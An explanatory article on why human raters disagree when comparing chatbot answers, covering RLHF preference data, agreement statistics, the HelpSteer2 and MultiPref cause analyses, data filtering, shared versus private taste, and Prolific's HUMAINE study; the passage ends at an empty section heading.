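# Disagreement of taste over style, tone and creative quality in chatbot answers

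## How chatbot answers are compared, and where taste enters

A chatbot can answer most questions in several acceptable ways: in a line or a page, in paragraphs or a list, briskly or kindly. Developers choose among these largely by showing people two answers to the same question, asking which is better, and training the chatbot to write more answers like the preferred one. The people who make these comparisons often disagree. Sometimes one of them has missed a mistake in an answer. But sometimes the disagreement is one of taste, where both have read carefully, know the same facts and understand the question the same way, and one still prefers the short answer while the other prefers the long one. The chatbot has to answer at some length and in some tone, so the developer must choose even though no fact settles which is better.

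A rater is anyone who judges chatbot answers, whether for pay or by voting as a user of the product. Raters judge preference pairs, each made up of one prompt (the message to the chatbot) and two candidate answers. Developers collect these choices because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, makes this point central to its case for preference data.

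### From one vote to a trained chatbot

In an invented example, the prompt is "How do I stop sliced apples going brown?" Answer A says in about 20 words to toss the slices in lemon juice, cover them and put them in the fridge. Answer B gives the same advice in about 150 words, adding that an enzyme in the fruit reacts with oxygen, that acid slows the enzyme down, and that lime juice works too. Both answers are entirely true, use plain paragraphs and have the same tone.

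The two answers usually come from the chatbot in training or a closely related model. The model has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and then to answer questions by imitating examples. Before the imitation stage, its output tends to drift off topic. Lambert gives the example of a model that was asked to complete a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued into internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

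Several raters then see the pair side by side. They follow an annotation guideline, the written instructions for comparing answers, which can run to many pages of priorities and corner cases. Many interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, with options such as "A much better", "A slightly better" and "about the same". Suppose five raters judge the apple pair, and three prefer A and two prefer B.

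Datasets usually keep only one label from these judgements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe the majority vote as the standard way to combine judgements, so the dataset records A as the "chosen" answer and B as the "rejected" one. A vote of five to nothing would have produced the same entry. Strength of preference tends to be lost too. In its early work, the developer Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary choice for training. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that in other datasets only one person judged each pair, so there is no disagreement to record. The "chosen" label means only that an answer was judged better than the one alternative on the screen, which may have been poor.

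The labels are used to train a reward model, a second language model that gives an answer to a prompt a single number as its score. Training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The chatbot then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they used it for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later models followed. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs). They trained the reward model on some 33,000 prompts, then ran the reinforcement learning stage on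 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

Raters never see most of the answers that the reward model scores, so a small preference about length can have a large effect. If short answers beat long ones often enough in a few thousand votes on subjects such as apples, the reward model will also score short answers highly on subjects that no rater judged, such as mortgages. Chatbot answers on those subjects can then become shorter too.

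Some developers adjust the chatbot on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, and many use a language model instead of a human rater for part of the judging. Lambert says that the balance of human and machine judgement behind the newest models is unknown. Developers still use human votes, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do to improve its models. Lambert also describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style, unlike the stages that teach question-answering or mathematical reasoning. If so, taste influences this stage more than any other part of making a chatbot.

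### How choices become scores

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that statisticians also use to rate the players in a tournament, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives A about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

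If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.4 and answer B a score of 1.0, the gap is 0.4 and the predicted chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. This matches the vote of three to two. Training works in reverse, looking for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A gap of about 0.4 fits the apple pair best when all five votes are recorded. If only the majority label is recorded, A has won its only comparison, so a wider gap always fits this pair better.

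That 60% can describe two different groups. In one, every rater picks A three times in five. In the other, three raters in five always pick A and the other two always pick B. The best-fitting gap is the same in both cases, though only in the second do the raters differ in their preferences. A choice also doesn't show why the rater made it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of two answers to a medical question, where the rater's pick does not reveal how much caution counted and how much concision did.

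### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answer pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who supplied their training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which they considered quite high for such a complex task. The baseline for comparison is 50%, the average agreement between two raters who choose at random.

Cohen's kappa builds the baseline in. It takes the agreement that two raters reached, subtracts the agreement to expect from luck, and divides by the most that they could have gained over luck:

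kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than chance would predict. If two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.23 / 0.50, or 0.46. The same choices can also be recorded as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "left" or "right". If both raters picked the longer answer in 80% of pairs, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and kappa falls to 0.16, because their shared preference for longer answers now counts as chance agreement. For graded scales, weighted kappa treats two slight preferences in opposite directions as a smaller disagreement than two strong ones.

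Neither measure explains why raters disagree. Two raters who guess will have a kappa near 0. Two raters can also disagree every time without guessing or making mistakes, if one always picks the shorter answer and the other always picks the longer. If the shorter answer is on the left half the time, their kappa, calculated from their left and right choices, is −1.

### Four reasons why two raters differ

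A rater may simply make a mistake. If answer B had also claimed that browned apple is poisonous, a rater who skimmed past the claim and chose B for its thoroughness would have made an error, and would probably change the vote once someone pointed the claim out. Xu and colleagues count sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults as sources of this kind of error, and think that better training and clearer guidelines can often reduce them.

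A rater may also be inconsistent. Given the same pair of answers, the same person may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday because they are tired or distracted, or because they never had much of a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time. Psychologists have known for decades that people will answer a question on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that much chatbot feedback on contested questions is of this kind.

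Two raters can also make different assumptions about what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one answer, the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server. The other answer showed a command line ready for input. Each answer fits one reading of the request, and a rater who assumed the other reading will mark it down. The rating guideline can be just as ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, so the three would be judging different qualities.

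A taste disagreement is a split between raters who share the facts, the reading of the request and the guideline, but still prefer different answers. One way to test whether the apple vote is a taste disagreement is to tell all five raters that the user is a parent packing a lunchbox, make sure they have noticed that both answers are correct, and ask them again a week later. If the same three still prefer A and the same two still prefer B, the split is over taste. The raters agree about what the extra 130 words contain, but may have good reasons to weigh it differently. One of the three might say that the extra words are padding, while one of the two might say that an explanation makes the advice easier to remember.

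People disagree in the same way over tone and literary merit. Lambert prints two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one blunt and one sympathetic, that give much the same advice about practice and rest. Lambert also prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question nobody can settle by looking up the answer.

Unlike the apples example, real pairs of answers usually differ in more than one way. In one pair that Zhang and colleagues list under length, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the answers run to 356 and 53 words. But the long answer is also a numbered list of things to consider, while the short one opens by saying that it depends on personal preference. A rater who prefers the long one may like detail, may like lists, or may think that the user wanted help with deciding. This last possibility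 is the hardest to rule out, because raters have to imagine what a stranger wanted. *GrowLoop* (2026), a paper on evaluating conversation, lists differences over expression separately from differences over the user's emotional state, but its own example, a brief reply that one rater finds cold and another finds properly restrained, could fit either category.

A steady preference also doesn't prove that a rater is expressing taste. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a rater's label as the true answer plus error, and divide the error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies and momentary noise. Their example of a lasting tendency is a rater without medical knowledge who marks a true statement about vitamin D and bone fractures as false on both passes. In the apples example, there is no true label to miss. Chew and colleagues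 extend their model to such tasks, where the right label may differ from one rater to the next.

### What each reason calls for

If the votes contain errors, a developer can have a second person check them, train the raters better, or discard the bad votes. If a request is unclear, the developer can add context to the prompt, tighten the guideline, or have the chatbot ask the user what they meant. If raters are inconsistent, repeated judgements show which votes to rely on, and Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude votes that reflect no preference or give them less weight.

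How to handle a disagreement of taste is much less obvious. More checking won't find a mistake, because nobody made one, and more context won't help raters who already share it. Majority rule gives everyone the short answer, including the two in five who like it less. A compromise of 80 words might please nobody. Tailoring the answer to each user requires finding out what each one likes. Ghafouri and colleagues think methods that represent several points of view should be used for genuine preferences, including tastes. Xu and colleagues go further and say that legitimate variation should not be eliminated at all, which is a claim about values and needs its own argument.

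A developer who mistakes differences in taste for errors will train raters until they agree, and the agreement will then look like quality. The opposite mistake is to preserve raters' errors as if they were matters of taste. Both mistakes are easy to make because raters often disagree and a majority label doesn't record why.

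## What HelpSteer2 and MultiPref show about why raters disagree

Researchers need every rater's vote on each pair of answers to find out how often raters disagree over taste. Public datasets had offered only one label per pair, so Zhang and colleagues got the individual votes for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref with help from the datasets' creators. They published these votes, then read samples of the split pairs to work out why the raters disagreed. They concluded that most disagreements come from individual preference rather than error. Their classification is based on about 300 pairs and on inferences about what the raters were thinking.

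### Two datasets with every vote on record

MultiPref, released by the Allen Institute for AI, has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. The raters compared the two answers directly, either calling a tie or choosing one and saying whether it was significantly or slightly better. All 189 raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers find people for studies, and each judged about 225 pairs on average.

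HelpSteer2 comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, and the version that Zhang and colleagues used has about 12,000 pairs of answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (*HelpSteer2*, 2024) took more than 95% of the prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and most of the answers from NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 US-based raters, working through the data company Scale AI, read both answers to a prompt but scored each one separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Three raters scored every pair, and two more joined if the first three were more than two points apart.

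Because HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores don't directly record which answer a rater preferred, Zhang and colleagues inferred the preference by subtracting one answer's score from the other's. They treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

### Which pairs count as split

Zhang and colleagues say preferences "diverge" when raters chose opposite answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Suppose three raters give answers A and B scores of 4 and 2, 4 and 3, and 3 and 4. The third rater prefers B and the first significantly prefers A, so the pair counts as diverging. If the first rater had given 4 and 3 instead, all three preferences would be slight and the pair would not count.

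By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both far from full agreement. In many diverging pairs, though, the preference was stronger on one side than the other. Zhang and colleagues set aside 500 MultiPref pairs for testing. Raters diverged on 178 of them, but significantly preferred opposite answers in only 74. In the HelpSteer2 test set, they did so in 69 of 147 diverging pairs.

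The 39% and the 24% are hard to compare because each extra rater makes a split more likely. If everybody preferred the same answer but one vote in ten was a slip, three raters would split on 27% of pairs and four raters on 34%. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 raters per pair and MultiPref had four, so the difference in rater numbers may explain some of the gap between the datasets. Occasional slips could also produce splits at roughly the observed rates even if raters had the same taste.

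The definition could also miss real differences in taste. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published a second set of judgements in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which NVIDIA collected alongside the scores by having raters compare the two answers directly. Their instructions were to choose "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of personal preference. If raters also treat differences in taste as slight when they give scores, a pair they disagree on only because of taste will show slight preferences on both sides, and Zhang and colleagues' filter will drop it.

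### Ten causes in four classes

Zhang and colleagues developed their list of causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would agree on the causes. A pair could have several causes.

When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, the coders' kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This test is strict because it counts "verbosity" and "verbosity and format" as a disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62 respectively. The coders agreed much more than chance would predict, but they still often differed about why raters had disagreed on a given pair.

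The ten causes fall into four classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Four of the causes concern response style, where Zhang and colleagues say individual taste matters more than content. The table gives their example of each. Its last two columns are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying each cause's share of diverging pairs by the share of all pairs that diverged (39% or 24%).

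| Style cause | Example pair | Diverging pairs, MultiPref | Diverging pairs, HelpSteer2 | All pairs, MultiPref | All pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail, explanation or illustration to give | Is a gold or silver necklace the better gift? 356 words against 53 | 38% | 44% | 15% | 11% |
| Format: whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings, and how to arrange them | How do Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots differ? A numbered list of points (spiciness, broth, sauces) against a heading for each city | 20% | 32% | 8% | 8% |
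| Aesthetic taste: which piece of creative writing is better | A refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". One opens in a "mumbling pot", the other in a "kitchen-bramble" | 14% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| Complexity: how much knowledge to assume | A user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat". One answer brings in the Copenhagen interpretation, the other speaks of "seemingly absurd consequences" | 10% | 10% | 4% | 2% |

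Unclear tasks, such as a request to act as a PostgreSQL server, accounted for 20% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. When refusals were at issue, raters disagreed about safety (for example, whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet), whether the model could do the task, whether it should comply or refuse, and which of two refusals was better. Safety accounted for 16% in MultiPref and the choice between two refusals for 20%, but both were 0% in HelpSteer2. The difference is probably due to MultiPref's prompts, some of which come from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests.

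Errors made up 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The coders found mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, and inferred that raters had missed them or judged them differently. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One answer offers the Pollard rho algorithm and the other the Sieve of Eratosthenes, but neither finds generators. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics has little to go on except how the answers read. A rater who spots both mistakes still has to decide which is worse, so not all disagreements in this class come from carelessness.

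### From diverging pairs to all pairs

Raters disagree over verbosity in about 15% of all pairs in MultiPref (0.39 × 0.38 = 0.148) and about 11% in HelpSteer2 (0.24 × 0.44 = 0.106). Format and aesthetic taste account for larger shares of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2, but their shares of all pairs are almost the same in both datasets, at about 8% for format and 5% for aesthetic taste. Errors account for between 5% and 6% of all pairs in both.

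These figures can't simply be added together, because a pair can have more than one cause. All ten causes add up to 161% in MultiPref and 162% in HelpSteer2, an average of about 1.6 causes per diverging pair. The four style causes add up to 82% in MultiPref, so style played a part in anywhere from 38% of the diverging pairs, if those causes overlapped as much as possible, to 82%, if they never overlapped. The same reasoning gives a range of 44% to 100% for HelpSteer2. If the coders were right about the causes, style therefore played a part in 15% to 32% of all pairs in MultiPref and 11% to 24% in HelpSteer2.

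Zhang and colleagues' best-known figure is that factors such as complexity, verbosity or the reading of an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements. This covers more than taste, because it includes pairs where raters understood the request differently. A pair influenced by taste may also contain an error. Zhang and colleagues don't show how they calculated the figure. Pairs without an error code make up 86% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2, which would be consistent with it, but that count would also include disagreements over refusals.

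### How far the causes can be trusted

The samples are small. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their percentages come from the 100 working pairs or the 50 new ones, but all but one of the percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50. In that case, the 38% for verbosity in MultiPref is 19 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 52%. Verbosity's share of all MultiPref pairs could then be from 10% to 20%. Complexity, at 10%, would be five pairs in each dataset. Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets, so its top rank is fairly believable, but the order of the other causes is much less certain.

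A bigger problem is that the coders inferred the raters' motives after the fact. Almost any two answers differ in length, layout and wording, so coders can nearly always find a difference in style to explain a disagreement. They can't detect a rater's mistake from the text of the answers, and none of the ten causes covers tiredness or a wrong click. Suppose one answer has 200 words and the other has 60, and a rater who preferred the long one clicked the wrong button. All three coders might attribute the disagreement to verbosity, and their agreement would seem to confirm that explanation.

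Some of what the coders called style may also reflect raters' guesses about the user, as with the necklace question. A rater who marks down the more technical answer about Schrödinger's cat may enjoy technical answers but think a beginner would not.

The raters' own explanations offer a partial check on Zhang and colleagues' ranking. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues asked raters to justify each choice in writing, then had a language model classify 6,618 of these justifications. Of these, 61.4% discussed correctness, 30.3% coherence or clarity, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Only 5.9% mentioned qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness. Raters mentioned verbosity far more often than complexity, which fits the ranking. Correctness is far more prominent than errors are in Zhang and colleagues' table, but the conflict is smaller than it seems. The justifications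 cover all kinds of pairs, including those on which raters agreed, and raters tend to agree about plain factual mistakes.

The analysis of the justifications also has a serious gap, because it leaves out dissenters' reasons. Wang and colleagues picked one justification per pair, always from a rater whose preference matched the overall result. The guideline will also have shaped what raters wrote, because it told them to prefer the shorter answer when the two were otherwise tied. A more direct test would compare what each side wrote about pairs that split the raters. The full collection has 24,698 justifications, an average of 2.71 per pair, which should be enough for this comparison.

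Raters may not agree about which answers are wordy. HelpSteer2's raters scored verbosity separately, relative to what the prompt seemed to call for. Wang and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.342 for these scores in the first round of collection, lower than the 0.465 for helpfulness. Two people who both dislike padding could vote differently on the necklace answers because only one of them thinks 356 words is too many for that question.

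Raters may also disagree because they read different parts of the answers, though this probably doesn't explain most splits. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they compared answers and found that they tended to skip the later part, especially in the answer they went on to reject. A rater may therefore reject a long answer without reaching the paragraph that won over another rater. But the study found no link between reading less and disagreeing more. Raters who re-read the text tended to agree with one another, and those who took long, looping routes through it tended to disagree.

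Researchers can also ask the people who disagreed. *ToxiREX* (2026) did this with annotators who had labelled toxic comments. Their answers had matched exactly on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. The annotators then went through their disagreements, corrected mistakes, and marked the cases where they thought another person's label was equally correct. After this, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of a comment, and the annotators usually accepted the other reading as valid. Preference labelling is different because two opposite votes can't both name the better answer. But raters could still say whether they had made a mistake, had barely cared, or would make the same choice again, which Zhang and colleagues' coders couldn't know.

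### The pairs that the public release left out

The ordinary public release of HelpSteer2 is poorly suited to studying why raters disagree, because Wang and colleagues first removed about 10% of the pairs, those in which raters' helpfulness scores for an answer were more than two points apart. Zhang and colleagues put these back, so they had about 12,000 pairs, compared with 10,681 in the public release.

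This was the last of several filters. Where there were more than three raters, Wang and colleagues kept only the three who agreed most. Scale AI also discarded the work of raters whom it considered "untrusted" or whose agreement with others was consistently low. Together, the filters removed about half of all annotations. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and to 0.791 after the final cut. Clearer instructions may account for part of the rise, but removing people who disagree raises agreement whatever their reasons, and a careful rater with unusual taste could be removed as unreliable.

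Wang and colleagues describe the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise, and acknowledge that differences can come from subjectivity or individual preference as well as misunderstanding. The filter can't separate these causes because it uses only the size of the gap between ratings.

NVIDIA's later datasets follow the same approach. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters used a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. If four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest votes, −1, 2 and 3, then dropped the pair because these were still four points apart. They also left out the 22% of pairs whose votes averaged out to about zero. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.878 after filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied a similar limit in *HelpSteer3-Preference*,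 which ended up with 40,476 pairs. They explain that a large disagreement suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. The limit removes the pair in both cases, even though the two explanations call for opposite treatment.

The practical case for filtering is that a reward model needs a clear signal. In the *HelpSteer2* paper, Wang and colleagues report that a model trained on their roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the same base model scored 73.9% when trained on a much larger Anthropic dataset. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. RewardBench also treats one answer in every pair as right, so it can't measure what a model loses when contested pairs are left out of its training. Keeping those pairs isn't enough by itself, though, because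 Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer in contested pairs about as decisively as when raters agreed.

### Other ways of sorting disagreements

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sorts pairs of answers by whether people could reasonably disagree, but not by what they would disagree about. The sorting depends on whether the prompt allows several correct answers or only one, and whether the two answers really differ or just paraphrase each other. Three people sorted 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. They found that 106 of the prompts allowed several correct answers and that 26 of the pairs were paraphrases.

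The broad category "several correct answers" would cover both the apple question, which raters understand in the same way, and the PostgreSQL request, which they don't. Zhang and colleagues' list is more useful for studying taste because it separates these. But unlike Padmakumar and colleagues' list, it has no category for pairs in which there is hardly anything to prefer. Raters who must choose between two paraphrases may vote almost at random, and a coder looking for a cause could mistake a trivial difference in wording for a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues' rule about slight preferences should remove many such pairs, but only if raters admit that their preference is slight.

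Padmakumar and colleagues also measured disagreement differently, by having three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. Their results are therefore predictions about a population, while MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain real votes from only a few people per pair. Neither method reliably shows how many users would be on each side of a particular split.

More recent work puts more weight on whether a disagreement follows a pattern. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and "signal" when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. On this view, the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues attribute to style would be signal, if the coders identified the causes correctly.

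*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and places both preferences and errors under the annotators. It separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. It also allows for sources to interact, as when an ambiguous sentence divides people according to their backgrounds. Similarly, the vague request in the necklace question may leave more room for a rater's own liking for detail. Considering annotators as a source also reveals a gap in Zhang and colleagues' categories, which sort pairs and not people. They can't show whether the rater who chose the 53-word answer about necklaces would choose the short answer to other questions too.

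## How to tell stable taste from noise

Two people with the same taste will still disagree sometimes if each of them is inconsistent, so a split vote doesn't prove a difference in taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people, who repeated 68% of their choices. Suppose each person had a true favourite in every pair and picked it with the same probability each time. That probability would have to be 80%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two people with the same favourite would then vote differently 32% of the time.

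This is only a rough guide, because ten people is a very small sample and some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better", but only 59% of those marked "slightly better".

One person's scores for a single answer can vary more. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". An accurate answer about geocaching got 89 and 15 from the same person. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

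### Shared taste, private taste and error

Psychologists who study beauty faced the same problem. They wanted to know whether people judge faces by a common standard or each by their own, and ordinary disagreement couldn't tell them. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, addressed this by dividing the variation in ratings into parts, which requires people to rate the same faces twice. Applied to chatbot answers, the model looks like this:

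rating = average appeal of the answer + rater's leniency + rater's particular liking for that answer + error

Shared taste is the variance in answers' average appeal across raters. Private taste is the variance in how much individual raters like particular answers, beyond those answers' average appeal. Error is whatever changes when the same person rates the same answer again. Leniency raises or lowers all of a rater's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect correlations.

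Two people who rate the same answers have only the shared part in common. One person who rates them twice brings both the shared and the private part to each session, and only the error is new. This gives two formulas:

correlation between people = shared / (shared + private + error)

correlation within a person = (shared + private) / (shared + private + error)

Dividing the first by the second cancels the error and leaves shared / (shared + private), which is the shared portion of stable taste. The remainder is the private portion.

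Suppose different people's ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.3, and one person's repeated ratings correlate at 0.6. Leaving leniency aside, shared taste then accounts for 30% of the variance in ratings, private taste for another 30% and error for 40%. Half of stable taste is therefore shared (0.3 / 0.6) and half is private. A researcher who knew only the correlation between people might attribute the other 70% of the variance to individual taste, although more than half of it is error.

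Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the method on 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among those who rated by their own taste, private taste accounted for 74% of stable taste in the paintings and 36% in the faces. The correlations for paintings averaged about 0.20 between people and 0.71 within a person, which gives a private share of 1 − 0.20 / 0.71, or 72%, close to the 74% reported.

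Leder and colleagues told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate what people in general would like. The private portion fell only from 74% to 68% for paintings, and from 36% to 27% for faces. People who rate chatbot answers often have to make a similar guess about what a stranger wants. If text is like painting, asking them to set their own taste aside won't remove much of its influence.

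### Why a reliable average can hide disagreement

Hönekopp's main complaint was that experts on facial beauty had misread Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability. Alpha shows how stable a group's average rating is, and it rises with the number of raters even if they agree very little. In Leder and colleagues' study, any two women's ratings of paintings correlated at only about 0.20, but with some 47 raters in each group, that was enough to produce an alpha of 0.92. By the same logic, a chatbot ranking can be very stable when thousands of people vote, even if their tastes are quite different.

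In Hönekopp's three experiments, private taste influenced judgements of facial attractiveness about as much as shared taste did. The balance depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.37 between people and 0.62 between repeated ratings by the same person, so about 40% of the stable variation was private. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.87, so only about 9% was private.

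The split between shared and private taste also depends on the material. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* notes that Hönekopp's results differed considerably depending on how varied the faces were. If a researcher removed the best and worst answers from the example with correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, shared variance might drop from 30 units to 10 while private variance stayed at 30 and error at 40. The private portion would then rise from 50% to 75%, although nobody's taste had changed. A study that pairs good chatbot answers with broken ones will therefore find more shared taste than one that pairs two good answers.

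In ratings of chatbot answers, the private part contains every stable difference between raters, including some that aren't taste, such as a gap in knowledge or a fixed idea of what "helpful" means.

Correlations can also leave out real taste along with leniency. For example, a researcher might record how strongly each rater prefers the longer answer in a pair. A rater who always wants more detail would score high on every pair, but the correlations would not reflect that constant difference. Hönekopp offers a second index that counts such differences as private taste. It changes the result little for paintings (79% instead of 74%), but without it a study of length could miss a consistent preference for longer answers.

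### Prolific's HUMAINE study

Prolific, the recruitment site that supplied MultiPref's raters, has a much larger study of chatbot preferences called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method and early results, and Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers the study through June 2026. The three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and so has a commercial interest in showing that human ratings are valuable. Prolific also keeps the conversations private, so outsiders can't check its measures of conversation content.

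Participants choose a topic and send the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three messages, they compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety, then pick an overall winner. They can call a tie on any of these. Prolific recruits participants across groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics in the UK and the US. The June run covers 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 non-tied votes on the overall winner.

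HUMAINE's participants judge answers to their own questions, so they don't have to guess what a stranger wanted. But no two participants judge the same answers, and Prolific hasn't asked anyone to judge the same conversation twice. HUMAINE therefore provides neither of the correlations that Hönekopp's method needs.

#### The 66% ceiling

Prolific tried to predict which answer each rater chose from the conversation, using length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from an LLM judge (a language model standing in for a human rater). The predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving an LLM judge both answers side by side, along with the rater's past reasoning, changed accuracy by about one percentage point. Sorting raters into hidden classes with different preferences didn't help. Prolific also had a language model explain a set of choices and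 turned the explanations into new measures, but predictions got 1.4 points worse when these measures were scored without revealing the chosen answer.

The remaining 34% could be private taste, inconsistency, or shared preferences that the measures don't capture. Prolific acknowledges that it hasn't run the test–retest study needed to tell stable preference from inconsistency. The results from the ten people in the memory study suggest how much inconsistency could matter. If people repeat 68% of their choices, even a predictor that knew each person's favourite in every pair would be right only 68% to 80% of the time. Its accuracy would be near 68% if the inconsistency were concentrated in near coin-tosses, and near 80% if it were spread evenly over all the choices. The low end is just above 66%, though the two studies differ too much for a close comparison. HUMAINE also pairs models whose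 contest looks most uncertain, which makes its votes harder to predict than votes on random pairings.

Prolific also found that a single underlying factor explains 65% of the variance in participants' five ratings. It thinks the match with 66% is probably no coincidence and sees the result as further support for the ceiling. This support is weak because the two numbers measure different things. If participants picked a winner at random and then favoured it on all five ratings, one factor would explain nearly all the variance, but nobody could predict the winner better than chance.

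Prolific also concludes that people mostly agree about which answer is better, partly because information about the rater didn't improve its predictions. But the run has only about two decisive votes per person, which is very little to learn anyone's taste from. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show how much private taste there is.

#### Judging styles that recur

Prolific found stable differences in how people choose a winner. It classified 48,864 votes by how the four detailed ratings related to the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the winner. In about 41%, some ratings favoured the winner and the rest were tied. In the other 17%, at least one rating went against the overall choice, as when someone preferred the friendlier model but thought the other had done the task better.

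Finer sorting produced about 15 patterns. The 9,681 raters with two or more comparisons repeated a pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. For example, a rater who had once produced a pattern that made up 10% of all votes would produce it again about 27% of the time. A rater's history also improved predictions of whether they would call a tie, raising accuracy from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

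This is good evidence that raters have lasting habits, but those habits may not reflect their taste in answers. Someone in a hurry may click the same column five times whichever model they prefer. Two people could fill in the form the same way but disagree about length, or both prefer short answers but fill in the form differently.

#### What demographics explain

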